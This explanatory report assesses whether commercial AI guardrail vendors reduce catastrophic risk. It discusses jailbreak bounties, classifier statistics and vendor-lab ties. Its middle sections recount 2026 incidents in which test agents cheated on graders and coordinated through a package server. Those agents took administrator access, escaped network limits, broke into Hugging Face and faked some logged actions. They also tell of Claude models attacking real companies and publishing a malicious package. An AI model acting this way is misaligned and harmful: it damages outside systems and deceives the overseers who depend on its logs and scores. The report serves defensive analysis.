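Anthropic researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. They focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs many reliable answers and can't easily tell when one is wrong.

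The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten CBRN questions. Nobody submitted a technique that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, nobody got more than six answers.

The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too many harmless requests. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the 405 participants never attacked this version, so their 3,000 hours of attempts don't show how well it resists human attackers.

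*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that comes closer to having both. As the model writes, a small program called a probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal calculations to indicate how dangerous the exchange looks. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already done the calculations. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate language model, which reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the scores from both stages to decide whether to block. Since the probe doesn't block anything by itself, Anthropic can make it oversensitive.

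Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, and it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight CBRN questions. No attack got all eight answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got more than five.

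Cunningham and colleagues call this the most robust system they tested, but the evidence for that ranking is thin. The system had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, while an earlier two-stage version had five in 569,000. At the earlier version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 failures, so a single failure doesn't show an improvement. Experts outside the prize program also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier version that the program had missed, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The newer system's result therefore shouldn't be treated as proof that no universal jailbreak exists.

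These numbers also can't be used to rank Anthropic's system above Qwen3Guard, because CeSIA's researchers measured the share of a fixed list that each filter caught, while Anthropic measured how hard people had to work to get through. Nobody has put the commercial filters through 1,700 hours of paid attacks on CBRN questions. Anthropic doesn't sell its classifiers as a separate product, so neither CeSIA comparison includes them. Anthropic's researchers say that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, among others, attacked various versions of the classifiers.

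Anthropic's filter probably does better at its particular task, though, because it covers a narrow subject. Its designers can concentrate on the boundary between ordinary chemistry and weapons chemistry, while a commercial filter has to cover hate speech, self-harm, fraud and anything else its customers want blocked.

Anthropic also controls the model, so it can install a probe. A vendor can't do this for an application built on a closed model, but it could for a company that hosts open-weight models.

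Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers scored the same jailbreak attempts. The scores of two text-only classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with those of the better text classifier, and combining the probe with a text classifier worked best. If this holds more widely, a business's text filter will often miss the same requests as the provider's text filter, and will add less protection than a calculation that assumes their mistakes are unrelated would suggest. However, the two text classifiers had very similar training, so a vendor's filter might share fewer mistakes with the provider's than they shared with each other.

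### Ten dangerous requests in ten million

Suppose a vendor's filter serves many customers and checks 10 million requests a month, 10 of which are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. The filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is better than several products in the table. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 dangerous requests. It also flags 1% of the other requests, or about 100,000. About one in 10,500 flagged requests is therefore dangerous.

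If the filter only blocks requests, this may be tolerable. About 100,000 people wrongly get a stock refusal, and most of them rephrase the question or give up. But the vendor can't ban or report anyone based on a single flag. Reviewing each flagged request for one minute would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten people working full time for the month. Several flags on the same account would be much stronger evidence, if the vendor could connect them.

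With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the same filter would produce about 5,000 false alarms. One person could read those in just over two weeks, and about one flag in 530 would be for a dangerous request. That ratio assumes the filter would still catch 95% of dangerous requests, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't measure a detection rate on real traffic.

Buyers can't yet tell from the independent tests which products have such a low rate. Several filters flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in BELLS-O, but Waibl and colleagues note that a filter with an actual false-positive rate as high as 1.3% could plausibly do the same. The vendor with 10 million requests could therefore get anywhere from zero to 130,000 false alarms. To show with reasonable confidence that a filter's rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

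## Whether the products help when an AI agent is hijacked or misbehaves on its own

Suppose the kitchenware shop's assistant issues 40 refunds overnight to customers who returned nothing. The assistant may have obeyed an instruction that someone hid in a complaint. Or the shop may have told it to raise the customer satisfaction score, and it found that refunds do that. Either way, the log of tool calls shows the same 40 refunds, each under $50.

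A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider put in text it reads, while a misbehaving agent oversteps in pursuing the task its owner gave it. Vendors' injection detectors look for the outsider's text, but the loss-of-control scenarios that worry researchers mostly involve agents misbehaving on their own. A log of tool calls isn't enough to tell which has happened, because the company also needs to know what the agent read before it acted.

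OpenAI describes a real case in which an agent misbehaved without any input from an outsider. During training, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent explored the machine it was running on, gave itself full control of it and changed the time directly, and it received a reward for doing so.

The functions that vendors sell for agents affect the two cases differently.

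| Function | Hijacked agent | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter on what the agent reads | May catch the hidden instruction | Usually has nothing to catch |
| Check on each action | May block a harmful action | May block a harmful action |
| Narrow permissions and credentials | Limit what the attacker gains | Limit the damage, unless the agent finds other credentials |
| Isolation and network limits | Can stop data from reaching the attacker | Keep the agent in, unless it finds a flaw |
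| Action logs | Help if someone reads them in time, and show the cause if they include what the agent read | Help if someone reads them in time, but may leave the cause unclear |

Only the text filter depends on an outside attacker being involved. The other functions restrict or record what an agent does, so they can work even if nobody knows why the agent is doing it. But they have to withstand an agent that may spend many hours looking for a way around them, and in 2026 several of them failed to do so.

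### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and, to a much greater extent, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

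OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server, which they began using to leave each other notes. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt is the Redwood researcher who proposed the plan for catching misusers. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say they noted any important removals.

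The trouble started with impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. Instead of solving them, the agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI first said they were looking for the test's solutions. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were worried about, so the agents could have cheated without leaving the test environment.

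Between July 10 and 13, the agents used login credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get administrator access to some of its internal systems. They read private data, including solutions to security tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

No outsider hijacked these agents, and OpenAI calls their behavior misaligned. But OpenAI also lists messages from other agents among the causes. As in a prompt injection, an agent that read the notes and joined the attack was acting on text from neither its developer nor its user. The text came from an agent with a similar task, though, and many recipients were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI now plans to train its agents to resist messages from unverified sources, which applies a defense against hijacking to misbehavior. A vendor's injection detector might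 also help if it screened messages between agents, but it would have to flag an offer of help from another agent, which is harder than flagging an order to ignore previous instructions.

### What failed, and who noticed

Several of the protections in the table failed at OpenAI. Many workloads shared a credential for the package server, and in June the agents exploited a flaw to turn that credential into administrator access. In July the network controls stopped one agent from reaching the internet directly, but the agent then got out through another flaw in the package server, which OpenAI had not known about.

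OpenAI also had warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious scanning inside its research systems. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym test and learned that agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, so they rebuilt it and removed the shared credential. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were on the public internet again just after midnight on July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

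On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not link the attack to its own agents until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

A better detector might have made little difference in June, because people had already investigated an alert and decided to let the test run. OpenAI lacked a rule about when to stop. It now expects its staff to pause an experiment after a serious alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company that buys a monitoring product for its agents needs a similar rule and someone authorized to apply it at night.

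Logs are also less reliable if the agent can alter them. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had faked some of their recorded actions in roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the company's later timeline, several security tools produced signals and the system rated their severity too low, so nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was under way. About 58 hours passed between the first leak from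 Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and the last recorded action on July 13, after the security team had cut off network access.

noze puts more weight on ordinary mistakes than on new flaws. For example, one stolen credential opened several internal systems because someone had given the account far too much access. Fixing that would have helped against a human burglar, a hijacked agent or a misbehaving one. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defenses at the point of attack.

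Guardrails also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face wanted to use leading commercial models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. These false alarms could have delayed its response to the emergency. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

### Anthropic's four incidents

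After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and the company added a fourth in September. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access. But because of a mistake in an environment built by Irregular, a commercial AI security company, the model could reach the internet without having to break out of the environment.

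In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 real systems ran it. In a third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

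In July, Anthropic called these events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that it wasn't in one. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and edited what it could see. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to think the system was real.

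Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. This is a milder form of misalignment than the grid agent's in the earlier example, because the Claude models pursued only the task they had been given, didn't work with other agents and didn't try to hide what they had done. Anthropic's change of view shows that incidents can be hard to classify from a log. It had the models' written reasoning in July and still needed weeks of experiments to decide that the behavior wasn't just an honest mistake. A deployer with only a list of tool calls would have much less evidence.

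The two affected companies that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed anything, but PyPI's own security system automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour. One of the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to a security company, whose scanner had installed it to check for malware. The package sent out the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into one of its databases.

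### Did any vendor's product play a part?

The published accounts credit no commercial guardrail, AI firewall or agent-permission product with preventing, detecting or stopping any of these incidents. OpenAI attributes its alerts on June 27 and July 19 to an unnamed "cybersecurity monitoring tool". The tool may well be a commercial product, but it detected network scanning and unusual account use, which conventional security software routinely looks for. The security company CrowdStrike appears only later, as an adviser that helped check OpenAI's findings. Hugging Face's disclosure names no AI security product, and neither do Anthropic's accounts of how it discovered its incidents.

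The best-documented cases of misbehaving agents therefore provide no example of such a product working. They also don't show that the products would have failed, since nobody says any were in place.

Irregular, the AI security company with the clearest role in the incidents, helped cause them. It isn't a typical guardrail vendor, since its main customers in this story are frontier labs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the problem arose in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. CyberScoop reports that the models involved included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and models from Anthropic.

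Irregular also explains why its monitoring missed the attacks. A model in a hacking test is supposed to hack, so existing monitors and most classifiers flag its permitted actions along with the forbidden ones. The important difference is whether the target belongs to the exercise, and a filter can't determine this from the command alone. Irregular calls the tools for protecting outsiders from a company's own AI agents "limited". That is a notable admission from a company in this business, though it also makes Irregular's failure look more excusable.

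### Would a guardrail have stopped the agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both checked whether the safeguards on their released products would have caught the agents. OpenAI says its filters would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym. This is true but not very informative. ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so the filters would have prevented the test as well as the break-in.

OpenAI reports a more useful result for "auto-review", a feature of its coding product in which a second model examines any action that needs extra permission and either blocks it if it is risky or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. OpenAI says a monitor that reads the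 models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Anthropic found that the hacking filter on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, but the check on actions in its coding product, Claude Code, would have blocked only two. It also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior.

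Some vendors sell similar checks on tool calls, so this is decent evidence that such a product could help with misbehaving agents as well as hijacked ones. But the two companies evaluated their own safeguards after the event, and they don't say how often those safeguards would have interrupted harmless work. The tests were also easier than real use, because an agent in an old recording can't try something else after a check flags its action. When OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent, it looked for another way out.

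A check is more likely to fail against many agents than against one. Suppose 700 agents each have a 1% chance of finding a way around it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9%, and that agent can tell the others if they share a message board. A check that reliably contains one agent may therefore fail to contain a group. OpenAI concluded that a company needs several independent controls because it shouldn't assume that any one of them will work.

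### What vendors say about the incidents

Security companies soon began explaining how their products related to the break-in. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, wrote that its existing rules "already watch" for this kind of behavior, and matched each stage of the attack to rules that customers could turn on. Matching rules to a published timeline is much weaker evidence that a product works than running it during an attack. Hugging Face also had tools that produced signals, but it had trouble recognizing how serious they were.

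Vectra AI argued that individual anomalies were just noise and that connecting them caught the intruder. That agrees with Hugging Face's first statement, but the later timeline suggests that they were connected late. The detection system was also Hugging Face's own, so its success is weak evidence of how well Vectra's product would have done.

Other companies used surveys. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes AvePoint's finding that 88% of organizations had at least one security incident related to agents in the past year. Even if the figure is right, it measures demand for a product, not whether the product works. It also doesn't separate agents that were hijacked from those that misbehaved on their own.

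Anzenna, another vendor, made the distinction well when it wrote that nobody had told the agent to attack anyone, but this isn't evidence that a product would have stopped the agent. McKerchar argues more modestly, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were mainly failures of containment and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Sophos also has an interest in this view, but the view fits what went wrong with the credentials and network connections.

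A vendor could provide much better evidence by giving a capable agent an impossible task in a sealed copy of a company's network, with the product switched on. The vendor would then report how far the agent got, how soon a person received a useful alert, and how many false alarms the product raised during a month of ordinary agent work.

### Why the checker must resist the system it checks

The strongest theoretical reason to connect this kind of security work with misalignment comes from FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that many methods for aligning an AI rely on a second AI as a helper. For instance, developers may train a helper on people's judgments, use it to score the main system's answers, and repeatedly adjust the main system to get higher scores. If the helper gives high scores to some bad answers, this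 process will tend to find them, and the main system will learn to produce those answers instead of what people wanted.

This can happen without the main system intending it, because the training process does the searching. Adversarial robustness therefore affects what goals an AI develops, as well as whether outsiders can misuse it. According to the essay, the risk is high when the helper's scores are used to train the main system, and low to medium when the helper only inspects it, which is usually all an enterprise guardrail does.

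Helpers may not become robust as they become more capable. FAR.AI's researchers tested this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The essay gives a 20% chance that anyone will solve robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever will.

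*Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) reported FAR.AI's later tests on text classifiers, including one that judged whether a response was harmful. Making the models about a thousand times larger cut the success rate of attacks on a spam filter from around 90% to 10%, but the benefit varied greatly between tasks. Training the classifiers on attacks worked better. By doubling the compute used for this training, a defender could double the compute an attacker needed, but the defender still had to use orders of magnitude more than the attacker.

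OpenAI's account of one of the 2026 incidents describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. The grader rewarded this, which reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI found that such behavior became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. A grader that was harder to fool might have produced a model less inclined to cheat.

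The other example is a monitor at Anthropic that checks models' reasoning after the event for sabotage and reckless behavior. When the company tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the attack because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated and no real harm was possible. The monitor failed even though Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight.

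What guardrail vendors learn about making classifiers hard to fool could be useful to alignment researchers building graders and monitors. But vendors mostly defend against people typing text, while a grader has to withstand a training process that tries enormous numbers of answers and keeps whatever scores well. FAR.AI also thought robustness already received a lot of attention and had made only modest progress. It was more excited about alignment methods that would still work when helpers such as graders and monitors were flawed, and a better filter contributes little to those methods.

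### Agents in testing, and agents with the wrong aims

Enterprise products monitor agents that a business has deployed. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened in testing, before or apart from any sale to a business. The developers had deliberately turned off their own filters, and would presumably have turned off a vendor's too. But a developer can keep isolation and network limits in place while it measures a model's full abilities.

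Some tests still need internet access. Irregular argues that a simulated attack is less realistic without it, since real attackers go online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on real systems. In such tests, someone has to decide which actions to allow and watch what the model does.

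Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. If so, a shop's guardrail will rarely have to detect it. Anthropic's view is open to some doubt, because the agent that took over a machine to change the time on a social media post was doing a task unrelated to hacking. BELLS-O doesn't resolve this because it didn't cover loss of control.

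A filter also doesn't change what the model tries to do. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement in its recent models' reasoning to changes in training. An outside check that blocked 90% of Mythos 5's harmful actions would lower its rate to about 8%, below that of the newer models, but Mythos 5 would still attempt such actions about 80% of the time, including where nobody had installed the check.

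## What passes between the vendors and the frontier AI companies

Even if a guardrail does nothing about catastrophic risk at the kitchenware shop, its maker could still reduce that risk by helping the companies that train the strongest models. It might test their safeguards or give them data on how models fail, or its best engineers might go to work for them. Several security companies do work for frontier labs, but much of that work concerns hijacked assistants and leaked records, which also worry ordinary businesses.

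### Gray Swan's contests and tests

Gray Swan, a startup in Pittsburgh, has the best-documented record. Some of its founders helped develop the automated attacks that O'Gara cited in 2023. In *Research-First AI Security*, Gray Swan advertises attack testing and run-time protection both to businesses that deploy AI and to the labs that build it. The company says everything it does draws on its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. A bank that buys protection from Gray Swan therefore benefits from attacks on frontier models, and the labs learn how their models fail.

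In a month-long contest in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan later reported that the UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and reviewed disputed results, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contributed to the $171,800 prize pool. The successful attacks led to unauthorized data access, illegal financial transactions and regulatory breaches. Shops and banks fear the same harms, so backing from a government and frontier labs doesn't make the contest a test of catastrophic risk.

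Some of Gray Swan's work on hijacking matters for larger risks because it involves much more capable models. A reference page titled *Gray Swan* describes the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which gave attackers up to 200 attempts to hijack the model while it was writing code. Hijacking a model that can find hundreds of flaws in a web browser could do far more damage than hijacking a refund assistant. The US government's AI testing center also worked with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several labs on a paper about hijacked agents, according to NIST, which houses the center.

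Gray Swan also tests the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with weapons. When Anthropic announced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, it thanked Gray Swan and Haize Labs, another attack-testing startup, for attacking prototypes. Gray Swan now publishes the results of its own attacks on 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. A separate test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The trouble at OpenAI in July began with this kind of cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in 18.6%. The kitchenware shop has no reason to pay for these tests, so they are good evidence that a security vendor can also work on catastrophic risks.

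The labs that Gray Swan grades are also its customers and sponsors. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the open-weight developer Reflection funded $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's autumn contest on prompt injection. These ties give Gray Swan a reason to avoid embarrassing the labs. Still, it published the poor result for Gemini 4 Hydrogen while Google was a sponsor.

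### Irregular and Lakera

Irregular's work for labs is further from ordinary business security. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names Pattern Labs, as Irregular was then called, among the outside groups that tested its o3 model before release. The groups had access to early versions and the final candidates. OpenAI has also said that the outside tests it arranged for GPT-5 covered long-running autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments and hacking. Labs can use such tests to judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but the tests don't provide those safeguards.

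Working with a vendor can also create risks. Claude models reached real companies through a faulty test environment that Irregular built, so relying on outside testers gave the labs another place where containment could fail.

Lakera, which mainly sells guardrails, has contributed through research. In October 2025, it published a benchmark of agent security with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, covering problems such as hijacking and data leaks. The benchmark uses attacks that players devised in a version of Lakera's public game. Like Gray Swan's work on Mythos Preview, it could help protect very capable agents, but it is of little use for evaluating weapons filters.

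### Who bought the vendors

A lab can also buy a vendor outright. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a company of 23 people whose software attacks a business's AI application and reports the flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. The tests would check for prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks and misuse of tools, and help companies keep records for regulators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) likewise describes the purchase as part of a push to help corporate customers. Promptfoo would therefore work on much the same problems for much the same customers inside a frontier lab.

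Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they would integrate their technology "within the model and infrastructure layers". If they do, their experience with business applications could improve OpenAI's models, though most of that experience is with the failures that companies pay to find.

They also promised to keep the software open source and compatible with other companies' models. As of November 2026, the software was still free to copy and modify, and its latest release was from October 25, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). The license matters more than the promise because it would let OpenAI's competitors keep using and adapting the existing code even if OpenAI lost interest.

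Most of the other buyers were general security companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI. *AI Safety* (2026), an article from the market-research company New Market Pitch, interprets the 2025 purchases as a sign that the first guardrails are becoming features of larger security products. The market for attack testing is consolidating too. Of the six commercial products that Agent Security Index lists, two belong to larger companies, and CrowdStrike has agreed to buy the maker of a third.

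These purchases bring the vendors closer to corporate security teams than to frontier labs. Like Cloudflare, a company such as Cisco could switch on a weapons filter for far more applications than a startup serves, but buying a vendor gives its customers no new reason to want the filter.

Some research has continued after the sales. Check Point had already agreed to buy Lakera when the benchmark with the UK institute came out. In July 2026, Cisco's researchers showed that they could get information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. They succeeded up to 88% of the time, and no model resisted completely, according to Constantin (2026), *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. Cisco is a very large company, so this work may not have come from the people who joined it from Robust Intelligence. The work still shows that a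 general security company will sometimes study catastrophic misuse and publish what it finds, though whether that makes anyone safer depends on how the labs respond.

### The assessors OpenAI chose

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, none of them mainly a guardrail vendor: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

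OpenAI's choice is explained by the tasks, for which a company that filters insults and card numbers has little relevant experience. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them. Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will examine the calculations inside models to help monitor and debug training. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating.

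OpenAI chose misalignment specialists when it wanted outsiders to look for misalignment. This is moderately good evidence that the labs don't expect enterprise vendors to have this expertise. It is weaker evidence about weapons filters, which the four groups' tasks don't emphasize. OpenAI was also under public pressure, so it may have wanted assessors whose names would reassure critics.

The critics weren't entirely reassured. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

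Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. An OpenAI board committee will get the full report.

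The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. Apollo Research had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. OpenAI published the results on July 9, the day before its agents started breaking into Hugging Face. But an internal research model did much more of the damage than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside tests of a finished product can't reveal much about a stronger model that the lab is using privately. The new assessments cover internal models, so OpenAI may learn something useful from Transluce's, but the public won't see the results about those models.

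### Safety researchers who sell to businesses

People and ideas also move from safety research into business software. In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a declared social purpose) and starting a product team that would first work on monitoring AI agents. Apollo now promotes Watcher, its monitoring product, on the website where it published *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

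Apollo is run by Marius Hobbhahn, who had warned Eric Ho that a testing organization could drift from the few companies with dangerous models to the many with ordinary ones. Apollo now has a reason to do that itself. So far it still works with frontier companies, and six of its staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI. The two businesses might help each other, because customers' logs could contain early examples of agents misbehaving, and a monitor built by people who study deception may catch things that an ordinary security product misses. But if most customers want to know why an agent deleted a spreadsheet, Apollo will be under pressure to put its best engineers on that.

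Ho's company, Goodfire, is the strongest example of a startup whose work reaches a frontier lab directly. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good without being bought. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That makes Goodfire less useful as an independent check, but it helps if the aim is to get a startup's methods into the training of a powerful model.

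Goodfire's success is stronger evidence for Mawby and Landes's general case for safety startups than for the case for guardrail vendors. Goodfire specializes in the internals of models, which guardrail vendors usually can't see.

Transluce is a nonprofit that also makes tools businesses can use, including one for analyzing what agents have done. It isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. So refusing a lab's fees doesn't remove every financial tie to the industry, though donors who can't control the results are less worrying than a customer who might not renew a contract.

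### What the labs would have done anyway

Suppose a vendor reports 20 flaws in a lab's weapons filter, and the lab's own staff would have found 15 of them before release. The vendor's contribution is the other five, or fewer if no attacker would have found some of those. People outside the lab might learn how many flaws the vendor reported, but they can't know how many the lab would have found without it.

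The 15 is probably often a large share. Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers itself. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used it to make GPT-5.6 harder to hijack, but kept it private because it worked too well to release, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026). Attack-testing vendors mainly sell automated attacks, so at least one large lab can make their main product itself.

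The labs also get help from governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers found a range of weaknesses in its classifiers, before and after release, and that its engineers used the findings to strengthen them. OpenAI gave the British team prototypes of its safeguards, the written reasoning of its internal monitors, and models with some guardrails removed, so that the team could look for ways to get help with biological weapons. These are the most detailed public accounts of outsiders improving safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

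Nonprofits do similar work. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that other developers were already using, so the developers of the two weaker models could have done much better with existing methods.

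This suggests that vendors could do more good at less careful companies than at the leading labs. Anthropic has a large team working on weapons filters and would probably manage without Gray Swan. A small developer of open-weight models, or a company that hosts them, may have nobody who knows how to build such a filter, but it could buy one.

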